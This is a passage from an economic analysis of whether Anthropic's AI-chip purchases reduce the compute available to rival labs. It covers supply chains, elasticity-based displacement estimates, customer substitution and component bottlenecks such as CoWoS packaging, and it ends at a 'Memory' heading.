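# Whether a new AI lab's chip purchases reduce the compute available to its rivals

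## What is in dispute, and how does an AI lab obtain compute?

Compute is the computing power available for AI work. It comes from accelerators, chips built for AI such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Developers use compute to train models, run experiments, and serve finished models to users, which is called inference. A frontier lab, a developer whose models are at or near the best available, needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A fairly small number of companies decide how many are made and who gets them.

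Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of these labs. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. They justified building frontier models on safety grounds, arguing that if powerful AI was coming anyway, cautious developers should be among those at the front. The company now uses compute on the scale of the largest AI developers. People who worry about the risks of AI disagree about how its purchases affect the compute available to its rivals.

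One view is that the supply of chips is fixed for now, because factories and data centers take years to build. Every chip that goes to a careful lab is then one that a less careful developer cannot have, so Anthropic's growth would hold its rivals back. The opposite view is that suppliers build to order, so Anthropic's money pays for chips and data centers that nobody would otherwise have built, and its rivals lose nothing. In that case, its purchases would add to the total effort to develop frontier AI.

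Both views surfaced in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on many benchmarks. Some observers had understood that Anthropic meant to stay slightly behind the frontier, and the release set off an argument about whether raising billions of dollars to compete did any good. Defenders suggested that Anthropic was diverting money from more dangerous organizations, but conceded that most of it would not have gone to OpenAI. They thought venture capitalists would probably have backed another start-up less interested in safety, and Google would have spent its share on its own AI work. They therefore saw moving some of Google's and Meta's funds and compute to Anthropic as good on balance, though this depended on how Google allocates resources internally. Sceptics doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI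 or anyone else to raise capital.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic, first announced in 2023, had already provoked a similar exchange. Defenders supposed that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put its billions into an AI company indifferent to safety. Critics replied that no such company was close to competing with OpenAI, so Amazon would have had no outside company to invest in. After others named xAI and Inflection as candidates, a more hostile argument followed, that perhaps those companies only got started because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. If so, Anthropic's entry raised its rivals' spending. The obvious reply was that ChatGPT would have drawn them in anyway.

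Nearly all of this concerned money, and a lab's funding doesn't always determine how much compute it can get. If chips are scarce, OpenAI might raise all the money it asks for and still have to wait for them. A sceptic can therefore be right that Anthropic didn't reduce OpenAI's funding but wrong to say the same of its compute. The reverse is also possible, since investors might be hard to find in a year when data centers have spare capacity.

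The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI can keep growing at their recent pace and raise total compute production as they do, or whether their growth will slow because cloud and semiconductor companies cannot keep up. It named the two labs as the most likely cause of that year's tight supply and of a rise of about 30% in hourly GPU rental prices. Either side could cite that rise, because higher prices push some users out of the market, as the fixed-pool view predicts, and also give suppliers a reason to build more.

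### From wafer to rental contract

How far either view holds depends on who controls each stage of supply. For example, Nvidia designs the H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024, but owns no chip factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the processors on 12-inch silicon wafers. Each wafer has room for about sixty processors and takes roughly three months to make. TSMC decides how to divide its advanced production among Nvidia, Apple, AMD and its other customers.

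The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one unit using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS, which runs on separate production lines with their own capacity. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging limits the number of finished accelerators, even if the other inputs are plentiful. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are made in much the same way, except that Google or Amazon, rather than Nvidia, commissions the design and places the orders.

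Nvidia chooses which customers to supply first when orders exceed output. Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the accelerators into servers, with eight H100s to a machine or, in the next generation, 72 GPUs to a rack. The servers then go to a data center with enough power and cooling. Its operator may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft) or a neocloud (a newer company, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out accelerators). CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut the time to weeks, according to Epoch AI. Given how long all the stages take, a chip that starts running in December probably began as a wafer in the spring or earlier. The pool of available compute is therefore close to fixed over a few months, and the serious disagreement is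 about what happens over a year or more.

The lab usually comes last in this chain. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI noted in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. When a lab is reported to be buying chips, it has usually signed a cloud contract. The lab promises to pay for a certain capacity over some years, and the cloud company either orders new chips or assigns chips it already has. Which of these the cloud company does matters a good deal for the dispute, and announcements do not always make it clear.

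Nvidia's annual filing for the year to January 2026 mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that brought in a meaningful amount of revenue by "purchasing cloud services from our customers". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the company as very likely OpenAI. The lab's demand reached Nvidia through the cloud companies that had bought Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic's contracts show how varied the arrangements have become. In April 2026 it signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google, already its main suppliers, and added CoreWeave as a supplier. According to Epoch AI, it then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of a second site and all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI had built to train its Grok models. The newsletter Augment Pulse reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone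 have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a special company that buys TPUs from Google and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic still rents these chips, but they no longer belong to a cloud company that could use them for its own work.

Landlords of this kind have power over who gets compute. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Fortune (2026) that whoever controls the data center currently controls how AI is applied. Price only partly determines who gets capacity. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains that when a cloud company gives compute to one customer, it can't use that compute for other customers or its own products. Microsoft could have reported higher growth at Azure, its cloud business, but kept capacity for its own software because software earns better margins and more over the life of a customer. Google has to weigh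 its cloud customers and its consumer products against Anthropic, in which it is also an investor. Compute that goes to Anthropic can therefore leave less for Google's own AI division, even if the two never bid against each other.

### Counting chips, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

A plain count of chips is misleading because one accelerator may do several times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 of an H100. Colossus 1 has roughly 220,000 GPUs according to Fortune, but about 300,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, because some of its chips are newer and faster than the H100.

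A chip's peak rated speed does not account for memory and networking, which can matter more than arithmetic when a model is serving users. Two fleets of chips with the same total rated speed may therefore differ noticeably in what they can do.

Contracts and press releases more often use gigawatts, since the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. Converting gigawatts to compute depends on which chips draw the power. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures for three common accelerators. The power figure includes the chip's own power and its share of the power drawn by the server and other computing equipment.

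| Accelerator | Watts per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | about 690,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | about 750,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | about 1,210,000 |

A gigawatt of GB200s, the generation after the H100, supplies about three-quarters more compute than a gigawatt of H100s. When companies report gigawatts, some count only the power that reaches the computers, while others count everything the building draws, including cooling. The building's total is 1.1 to 1.7 times the power that reaches the computers, so a site that draws one gigawatt may deliver about 590 to 910 megawatts to them.

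OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million, with a plausible range of 840,000 to 1.7 million. The range is wide partly because the main evidence is a memo to investors from OpenAI, which has an incentive to misstate a competitor's capacity. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts.

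Announced totals can far exceed the compute a lab will have soon. Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon covers up to five gigawatts and more than $100 billion of spending over ten years, as Augment Pulse reports, but Amazon aimed to have only about one gigawatt of Trainium running for Anthropic in 2026. Comparing the announced total with the compute rivals have today would greatly overstate how much Anthropic has taken from them.

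### Fewer chips for whom?

"Anthropic's purchases take compute from its rivals" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim may mean that everyone else combined has fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to, among other things, the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media, models for biology and robotics, and smaller companies that run freely downloadable language models. Rising rental prices, or cloud companies turning customers away, would suggest that others have fewer chips, but would not show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind had fewer.

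To show that a new lab's purchases leave rival frontier labs with fewer chips, one has to know who would otherwise have got them. DeepMind cannot use the Google TPUs that Anthropic rents, so Epoch AI leaves them out of DeepMind's total. That total reflects who has the chips today. Had Anthropic never existed, Google might have given them to DeepMind, rented them to another cloud customer, used them to rank search results, or ordered fewer. Sometimes the transfer is more direct. In 2024 OpenAI took over capacity originally intended for Musk, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). A rival can also lose out in this way while total supply is growing, if another lab secures a site the rival had counted on.

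People worried about dangerous AI care most about the claim that rivals' training runs shrink, which is the hardest to establish because a lab that loses chips can choose what to cut. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A shortage might therefore slow service for users, tighten usage limits or reduce experiments without delaying the next large model.

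When Musk leased out Colossus 1, his company gave up a whole data center to a rival and, by his account, did no less training. In remarks reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Musk said he was comfortable leasing the site because his company "had already moved training to Colossus 2". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Axios that Grok had never had enough users to fill the capacity. Musk was explaining a deal he had just made, and the spare chips could in principle have gone into a larger training run or more experiments. Still, it would be badly wrong to count the lease as removing some 300,000 H100-equivalents from a competitor's training.

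## How can the share taken from others be calculated?

When a lab orders 100,000 accelerators, the share that would otherwise have gone to other users is called the displacement fraction. The rest, which suppliers make only because of the lab's demand, is the capacity response. Nobody can observe either, because that would mean watching the same market with and without the lab. But economists can calculate both if they know how strongly buyers and sellers react to price.

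### The elasticity formula

A new buyer pushes up the price of chips, so suppliers make more and existing buyers buy fewer. The price settles where the extra production and the reduced purchases add up to the number of chips the newcomer buys. If suppliers respond strongly to the price and existing buyers hardly respond, nearly all of the newcomer's chips come from extra production. In the opposite case, nearly all of them would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

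Elasticity puts a number on each reaction. Let s be the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by one percent, and d the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases. A price rise of r percent then brings out s × r percent more chips and leads other buyers to give up d × r percent. The lab's purchase must equal the sum, which is (s + d) × r percent of the market. Dividing each part by the whole removes r:

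Capacity response = s / (s + d)

Displacement fraction = d / (s + d)

Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, prove this for a competitive market, using the slopes of the supply and demand curves in place of elasticities. They show that when a consumer who worries about climate change buys less, total output falls by less than the consumer gives up, because the lower price leads other people to buy more. Similarly, when a lab buys chips, the higher price leads others to buy fewer, so total output rises by less than the lab buys.

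Kaufmann and colleagues show why even a purchase too small to move the price noticeably can reduce what other buyers get. In a market of a million chips where s and d add up to one, buying one more chip raises the price by about a ten-thousandth of a percent, but that rise applies to a million chips. If d is 0.9, the other buyers together give up 0.9 of a chip. Real prices move in steps, so one small purchase will usually change nothing and occasionally change a lot, but the average effect is probably much the same.

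The same ratio determines how buyers and sellers split the burden of a sales tax. If a government taxed accelerators at $1,000 each and sellers absorbed $900 of it, the displacement fraction would be 90%. A good study of such a tax would therefore be useful evidence in the dispute about Anthropic.

Animal advocates use the formula to estimate how much meat production falls when one person stops buying meat. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* multiplies the amount of meat that person gives up by s/(s + d). Consequential life-cycle assessment, a method for estimating how a decision changes pollution, uses similar reasoning. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment* uses supply elasticity to measure how far one product replaces another.

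Animal Charity Evaluators treat the supply and demand curves as straight lines near the current price, which is exact only for very small changes, and frontier labs buy in large amounts. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, found that some related formulas for adding an outside quantity to a market hold only for tiny additions or straight-line demand. For chip purchases, the error seems tolerable. In a market of a million chips where s is 0.1 and d is 0.9 at every price, a purchase of 100,000 takes about 89,500 chips from other buyers, while the formula gives 90,000. For a purchase of 500,000, the share taken from others is 87% instead of 90%. But a purchase that large would raise the price by nearly 90%, and elasticities measured at the old price probably would not apply at the new one.

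### An example with 100,000 accelerators

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose d is 0.9. In the short run, factories are already running at capacity, and a 1% rise in price increases chip production by only 0.1%, so s is 0.1. The displacement fraction is 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 90%. Of the lab's 100,000 accelerators, 90,000 would otherwise have gone to other users, and 10,000 are additional production.

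Suppliers can respond much more when they have several years to build. If s rises to 2, the displacement fraction is 0.9 / 2.9, or 31%, so about 31,000 of the accelerators come from others and 69,000 are new. The fixed-pool view could therefore be roughly right in the short run and the build-to-order view over several years.

But buyers also adjust over time. A company that finds chips too expensive may have no alternative this month, but over three years it can move to smaller models or drop a project. Using the same d for both periods therefore probably understates long-run displacement. If d also rose to 2, half of the lab's chips would still come from others.

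The value of s might also be far above 2. In the debate about meat, the forum post *How much does consumption affect production?* recommends assuming that eating one chicken less leads to about one chicken less being produced in the long term. That is right if an industry can expand without its costs rising, which makes s infinite and displacement zero. *Misapplied economics and overwrought estimates* gives the example of haircuts, which need not get more expensive as a country's population grows. One reply was that a larger population also supplies more labour, the main input to a haircut. A new AI lab, however, adds demand for chips without adding chip factories. For accelerators, s would be very large only if suppliers could keep adding factories, memory lines and power at about the same cost.

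### Customers who would have gone to a rival

So far the example has treated the whole purchase as new demand. But a lab buys many of its chips to serve customers, and some of those customers would otherwise have paid another lab for a similar model. That lab would have needed chips to serve them.

Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 accelerators do work of this kind. Without the new lab, its rivals would have bought 60,000 accelerators to serve the same customers, so this part of the purchase gives suppliers no extra reason to build. Only the other 40,000 are net new demand, and the elasticity formula applies to those alone. Suppliers build 4,000 extra accelerators in the short run and about 27,600 in the long run. The rest of the lab's 100,000 come from others: 96,000 in the short run and about 72,400 in the long run.

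If c is the share of the lab's chips that serve such customers, the full calculation is:

Displacement fraction = c + (1 − c) × d / (s + d)

Customer substitution makes little difference in the short run, when most of the chips come from others anyway. In the long run it more than doubles the displacement fraction, from 31% to 72%. Because of substitution, 60% of this lab's compute would otherwise have gone to its rivals even if suppliers built every extra chip that anyone ordered, at no higher cost. So someone who thinks that Anthropic's purchases don't reduce its rivals' compute must believe both that suppliers build as many chips as are ordered and that few of Anthropic's customers would have gone elsewhere.

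In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. They tracked the most popular models around the launch of each major new one. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took usage from older Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models. This mostly shows what happens when customers upgrade, not how many would have gone to OpenAI or Google if Anthropic had never existed. Without Anthropic, someone who moved from one Sonnet to the next would have had to use another company's model or do without.

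Over longer periods, the same data suggest that many customers have alternatives. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage reached 50% in early 2025, then fell as new Gemini models raised Google's share above 40% by mid-year. Part of this shift may come from new customers rather than existing customers switching.

A price cut by OpenAI is closer to a test. It heavily discounted two of its models, Terra and Luna, from late July to mid-August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, and most of the share gained came from other labs rather than from OpenAI's other models. The other labs' usage may not have fallen by the same amount, since total usage may have grown. OpenRouter's users can also change models more easily than most. In data from Microsoft's cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using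 several models put over 90% of their usage through one.

A value of zero for c is implausible for a lab that sells to software developers, who can choose among several comparable models. A value of one is also implausible, since some work probably happens only because a particular model is good enough to do it. None of this shows where c falls between the two. The chips a lab uses for its own research don't count towards c, because they don't serve customers who would otherwise have used a rival.

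### Which users lose chips, and what would they have done with them?

When higher prices lead other buyers to purchase fewer chips, each group's share of the loss depends on how many chips it buys and how sensitive it is to price. That share equals the group's purchases times its price elasticity of demand, divided by the sum of that product over all groups.

In the same invented example, suppose that rival frontier labs buy 40% of the chips and have an elasticity of 0.45, because they have plenty of money and badly want compute. Everyone else buys 60% and has an elasticity of 1.2, so the weighted average is still 0.9. The frontier labs' share of the loss is 0.4 × 0.45 / 0.9, or 20%, which is half their share of purchases. Suppose also that a quarter of the chips they give up would have gone to training.

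| Invented example | Short run (s = 0.1) | Long run (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators the lab gets | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Rivals would have bought for the same customers | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Net new demand | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Newly built | 4,000 | 27,600 |
| Others give up because of price | 36,000 | 12,400 |
| Of these, from rival frontier labs (20%) | 7,200 | 2,500 |
| Of these, from training (25%) | 1,800 | 600 |

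A displacement fraction of 96% therefore means that rivals lose 1,800 accelerators from training, under 2% of what the new lab bought. The result depends heavily on how one treats the 60,000 accelerators used to serve customers. If all of those customers would otherwise have gone to frontier labs, those labs have 67,200 fewer accelerators in the short run, but 60,000 of those would have been serving customers. Applying the one-quarter training share to all 67,200 would give a training loss of 16,800, about nine times the 1,800 above.

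The smaller figure is right if the rivals' research budgets do not depend on the customers they lost. That may be true of a lab funded by investors. But a lab that pays for research out of revenue would have to cut that research, and chips bought to serve users can also run experiments when demand is low. The true loss would then lie somewhere between the two figures.

### Compared with what?

The displacement fraction compares the actual world with one in which the lab does not exist. Different ways of imagining that world give different values.

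The easiest comparison leaves Anthropic in place and removes a single contract. It suits questions such as whether Anthropic should sign for another gigawatt. Without the contract, most of Anthropic's customers would stay, at least for a while, and put up with slower service or tighter limits. Customer substitution is therefore likely to be low, and the estimate depends mostly on the elasticity formula.

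If Anthropic had never been founded, its investors would have had billions of dollars to put elsewhere. If they had backed another start-up that bought 15,000 of the 40,000 accelerators counted above as net new demand, only 25,000 would be new. New capacity would fall to 2,500 accelerators in the short run and about 17,200 in the long run. The displacement fraction would rise, but part of the loss would fall on a start-up that never existed. People who support Anthropic on safety grounds may still count that loss, because they expect the start-up would have been less careful.

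Other differences have the opposite effect. If Anthropic's entry helped draw xAI and others into the race, as some critics believe, then rivals would have wanted fewer chips without it, and Anthropic is indirectly responsible for some of the demand that suppliers have been expanding to meet. In a third possible world, Anthropic stayed a little behind the frontier, kept some customers and needed fewer chips. People who argue about whether the company "adds compute" often have different worlds in mind, and an elasticity can't determine which one they should use.

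Other users' chip holdings should always be compared with what they would have had without the new lab, rather than with what they had last year. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose the total grows at that rate, from 1 million chips to 3.3 million in a year, and a new lab gets 300,000 of them. Other users' holdings have tripled to 3 million. But if the displacement fraction is 90%, they would have had 3.27 million chips without the lab, so its purchases have left them with 270,000 fewer.

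Growth over time comes largely from things that s does not measure, such as better chip designs, factories begun years ago, and demand from other buyers. A high growth rate shows that suppliers can expand, but not that they expanded because of one lab or could have expanded further if that lab had ordered more. A rival's fleet can also shrink without another buyer having taken its chips.

### When the price does not balance supply and demand

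In the formula, some users do without because prices rise. But some suppliers hold prices steady in a shortage and decide who gets the goods by queue, contract or preference. TSMC has a reputation for charging less than it could in a shortage. If output is fixed and every buyer wants more at the going price, each chip the new lab gets is one that another buyer does not get, so the displacement fraction is 100% whatever the value of d. The buyer who misses out is whoever was next in the queue, and that buyer may be willing to pay far more than the chip's price.

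A steady price can also mean that a purchase takes nothing from other buyers. Kaufmann and colleagues consider a policy that holds the price to consumers fixed while supply adjusts to demand. One person's purchase then doesn't raise the price for others, so they buy as much as before. Much the same is true of a chip company that keeps its list price and builds to order. A stable price is therefore compatible with complete displacement or with none. To tell which, one has to know whether the supplier has spare capacity.

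Chip rentals are rationed partly by price, even if wafers further up the supply chain go to customers by allocation. Rental prices move a great deal. The price of renting an H100 fell 41% from its peak in May 2026 and then recovered 20% from its June low, according to a series from the prediction market Kalshi in Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations*.

Another problem is that the dominant seller, Nvidia, has some freedom to set prices, since its chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) extended the rules about who bears a tax from competitive markets to those where sellers have market power. The equations that Miklós-Thal and Shaffer corrected appeared in its published version.

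Market power can make a large difference to how many chips other buyers lose. Suppose a monopolist can make any number of chips at the same cost per chip, and charges everyone the same price. In a competitive market, such flat costs would mean no displacement. But when a new lab arrives wanting a set number of chips, the monopolist can increase its profit by raising the price. If the other buyers' demand is a straight line, they give up half a chip for each one the lab buys. If their demand has a constant elasticity of 2, they give up two, and total output falls.

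These results assume that the seller charges every customer the same price. A seller that negotiates with each customer can charge the new lab more without changing anyone else's terms, and if the cost per chip doesn't rise with output, the lab's purchases then displace none of its rivals'. When factories are full, market power mostly affects who gets the profit, since the seller cannot make more chips at any price. The invented demand elasticity of 0.9 is also inconsistent with a monopolist that is free to choose its price, because at that elasticity it could raise the price and earn more revenue from fewer chips.

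The formula also covers only one market, but buying accelerators affects the markets for memory, power and construction too. Rajagopal's *A Step Towards a General Framework for Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* sets out a more general version with several linked markets. With enough data, such a model could count memory that would have gone into a phone as part of what an accelerator purchase takes from other buyers, without counting it as a loss to a rival lab.

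### When displacement is only delay

A buyer that loses its place in the queue usually gets its chips later. Suppose a factory makes 400,000 chips a month, all already ordered, and an order for 100,000 goes to the front. Everyone behind it still gets every chip they ordered, but about a week later. That delay is equivalent to a temporary shortfall, because on any given day until the factory catches up, the other buyers have received 100,000 fewer chips in total than they otherwise would have.

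Displacement over a period can be measured in chip-years, where one chip-year is one chip in use for one year. In the simple example without customer substitution, if the number of displaced accelerators falls steadily from 90,000 to 31,000 over two years as new capacity arrives, others are short by an average of 60,500 accelerators, or 121,000 chip-years in total. The lab gets 200,000 chip-years over the same period, so the displacement fraction for those two years is about 60%. Neither the short-run figure of 90% nor the long-run figure of 31% describes the period well.

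How quickly the share taken from others falls depends on how long suppliers take to build. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and some of the largest data centers take longer, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If the new lab keeps growing, each purchase starts a new shortage before the last one has ended. Rivals may then have less compute for years than they would have had otherwise, even though suppliers eventually respond to every order. A buyer that waits long enough may receive a newer and faster chip than the one it lost, which partly makes up for the delay.

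### When volume makes chips cheaper

In some industries, more production lowers costs. Chipmakers learn to waste fewer wafers, and they spread design costs over more units. A new buyer might eventually make chips cheaper for the other buyers, which would bring long-run displacement below the formula's figure and perhaps below zero.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated this effect from orders that chip designers placed with contract manufacturers between 2004 and 2019. They found that a producer's costs fall by about 22% each time its experience doubles, with a likely range of 16% to 28%. Experience includes the producer's own past output of a type of chip, its output of other types, and foreign manufacturers' output of the same type. A producer learns about seven times as much from a chip it makes itself as from one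 made abroad, but foreign output is often more than seven times larger, so the producer probably learns more from foreign output in total. The data exclude memory chips and end before the AI boom.

One lab's effect is much smaller than 22%, because a single purchase does not double a manufacturer's experience. Suppose a manufacturer has experience equivalent to making 5 million chips, including what it has learned from others, and sells a million a year. In the long-run example, the lab's demand adds 69,000 chips, or 1.4% more experience. This cuts costs by about 0.5% at the estimated rate. If the manufacturer passes on the whole saving and d is 0.9, other buyers get roughly 4,400 more chips a year. This offsets a small part of the 31,000 they lost, though the offset would grow if the lab kept buying.

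In the short run there is almost no offset, because a factory already at full capacity makes the same number of chips whoever buys them, and the manufacturer learns just as much from making them for Google as for Anthropic. A new lab's demand can lower costs through volume only to the extent that it has raised output.

### What values do the elasticities have?

No one seems to have published an estimate of the elasticity of supply or demand for AI accelerators. The available figures measure related quantities, and some would be badly misleading if used in the formula.

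Goldberg and colleagues estimated two elasticities of substitution for chip manufacturing, 16.5 and 7.0. The larger one measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers in different countries when their relative prices change, and the smaller one measures how readily they switch between generations of manufacturing technology. A buyer that moves its order from Taiwan to South Korea has not reduced the total number of chips it wants. Neither elasticity measures how total demand responds to price, so using 7.0 as d, with s at 2, would produce an unjustified displacement fraction of 78%.

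The nearest estimate of demand, by Demirer and colleagues, is for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for using their models. They compared companies that offer the same openly available model on OpenRouter at different prices. When one company's price was 1% higher, its usage was about 1.11% lower. Much of that usage went to another company, so they expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller. They also think demand may respond more to price over longer periods, because firms take time to decide how much to use AI.

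Demand for chips is probably less sensitive to price than demand for tokens, since chips are only part of the cost of a token. If accelerators account for half of a token's price, and a 1% rise in token prices cuts usage by 0.8%, then a 1% rise in chip prices cuts usage by about 0.4%. The one-half and 0.8% figures are again invented. The calculation also leaves out research and training, where a lab's need for chips doesn't depend directly on token prices.

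There are only assumptions about supply. *GATE* (2025), which models how AI automation could affect the economy, describes the supply of compute equipment as "likely highly inelastic" over periods too short to build new factories and data centers. It assumes that the cost of rapid expansion rises much more steeply than it does for ordinary equipment, and becomes significant once the stock grows by more than about half in a year. This supports a low s in the short run but doesn't give a value for it.

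The table shows the displacement fraction for a range of possible values, before any customer substitution.

| | d = 0.4 | d = 0.9 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| s = 0.5 | 44% | 64% | 80% |
| s = 2 | 17% | 31% | 50% |

When s is 0.1, others lose at least 80% of what the lab gains for every d in the table, so the lack of a demand estimate hardly matters over a few months. Over several years, both demand and customer substitution matter much more. If 60% of the lab's chips serve customers whom rivals would otherwise have served, the lowest figure in the table rises from 17% to 67%.

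## Which chip components are in short supply?

The component that runs out first limits how many accelerators can be made. Suppose, with invented figures, that one month's supplies include enough processors for 120,000 accelerators, enough packaging for 100,000 and enough memory for 80,000. Output is then 80,000, even if TSMC doubles its packaging capacity. If the memory makers instead raise their output by half, accelerator output rises only to 100,000, because packaging has become the limit. The supply of accelerators therefore responds to higher prices about as much as the supply of the scarcest component does, however quickly the others expand.

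Which component is scarcest also affects who loses supply when a new order arrives. If the component's supplier has idle capacity, it can fill the order without reducing anyone else's supply. If it has none and only AI chips use the component, fewer are left for other AI chips. If phones use it too, some of the loss may fall on phone makers.

### How Epoch AI estimated the use of components

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of each component went to the American chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

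Companies don't publish these figures, so Epoch AI estimated use and supply separately and divided one by the other. To estimate use, it inferred the number of accelerators each designer sold, mostly from revenue. It dated each chip eight to ten weeks before its sale, when the factory would have used the parts, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then multiplied the number of chips by the parts in each, allowing for defects.

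It estimated the supply of processor wafers by dividing TSMC's wafer revenue by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up because TSMC has about 90% of the market. For packaging capacity, it drew a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it started from estimates by Micron, one of the three makers, that the market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

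| Share of world supply used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 86% | 84% |
| HBM, by value | 64% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

The annual totals are more reliable than these quarterly figures. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, and in many of the runs for packaging in early 2025, the four designers used more than the total supply, which is impossible. The 97% figure for memory depends on guesses about how many of Nvidia's unfinished chips already contained HBM. The HBM figures are also in dollars, so they overstate the physical share of supply used by a designer that buys the newest and most expensive memory.

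The remainder includes other designers' orders, errors in the estimates and any idle capacity, so it isn't necessarily spare. A high share doesn't prove a shortage, since AI designers would buy nearly all the HBM even in a glut, but it does mean a new buyer could take little from anyone outside AI. Evidence of a shortage has to come from what suppliers and their customers say and do.

### Packaging

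CoWoS packaging connects the processor to the memory through a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Mistakes are expensive because the manufacturer usually has to throw away the processor and memory along with the failed package.

Packaging was the main limit on accelerator output in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used almost all of TSMC's capacity. Nvidia was then moving to its Blackwell chips, which needed a newer, more complicated version of CoWoS. TSMC raised its total capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and the share used by the four designers fell to around 85%. By mid-2025, according to industry reports cited by Epoch AI, stocks from the older version were building up while the newer version was still in short supply, so spare capacity for one type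 of package evidently didn't help buyers much if they needed the other.

Packaging is probably the easiest of the three components to expand. TSMC spends 10% to 20% of its investment budget on packaging, testing and some smaller items combined, compared with 70% to 80% on advanced wafer production. But AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the company's October results call, reports that TSMC now makes packages five times the area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, and is developing packages nine and fourteen times that area. Fewer large packages fit on a wafer, so the number of accelerators TSMC can package will grow more slowly than its wafer capacity.

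Reports in 2026 disagree about whether the packaging shortage is ending. TechSoda, a semiconductor consultancy, argues in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) that memory has replaced packaging as the bottleneck. It cites a June forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end. A month later, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

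Wei was answering a question about Intel's competing packaging process, so he had a reason to attribute customers' interest in Intel to a shortage rather than a better product. Yet he also welcomed Intel's capacity because it would let TSMC sell more wafers, which makes sense only if some customers can get processors but can't get them packaged. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* (Chen, 2026) found that packaging was still short in September. By October, TSMC had signed an agreement with another manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, to increase its supply of packaging and related work.

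TrendForce and Wei may both be right, since a 10% gap is still a shortage. With a gap that size, there is no spare packaging capacity, so a new order uses capacity that would have gone to another AI chip. If TSMC keeps expanding at this rate, spare capacity would probably appear in packaging first.

### Memory

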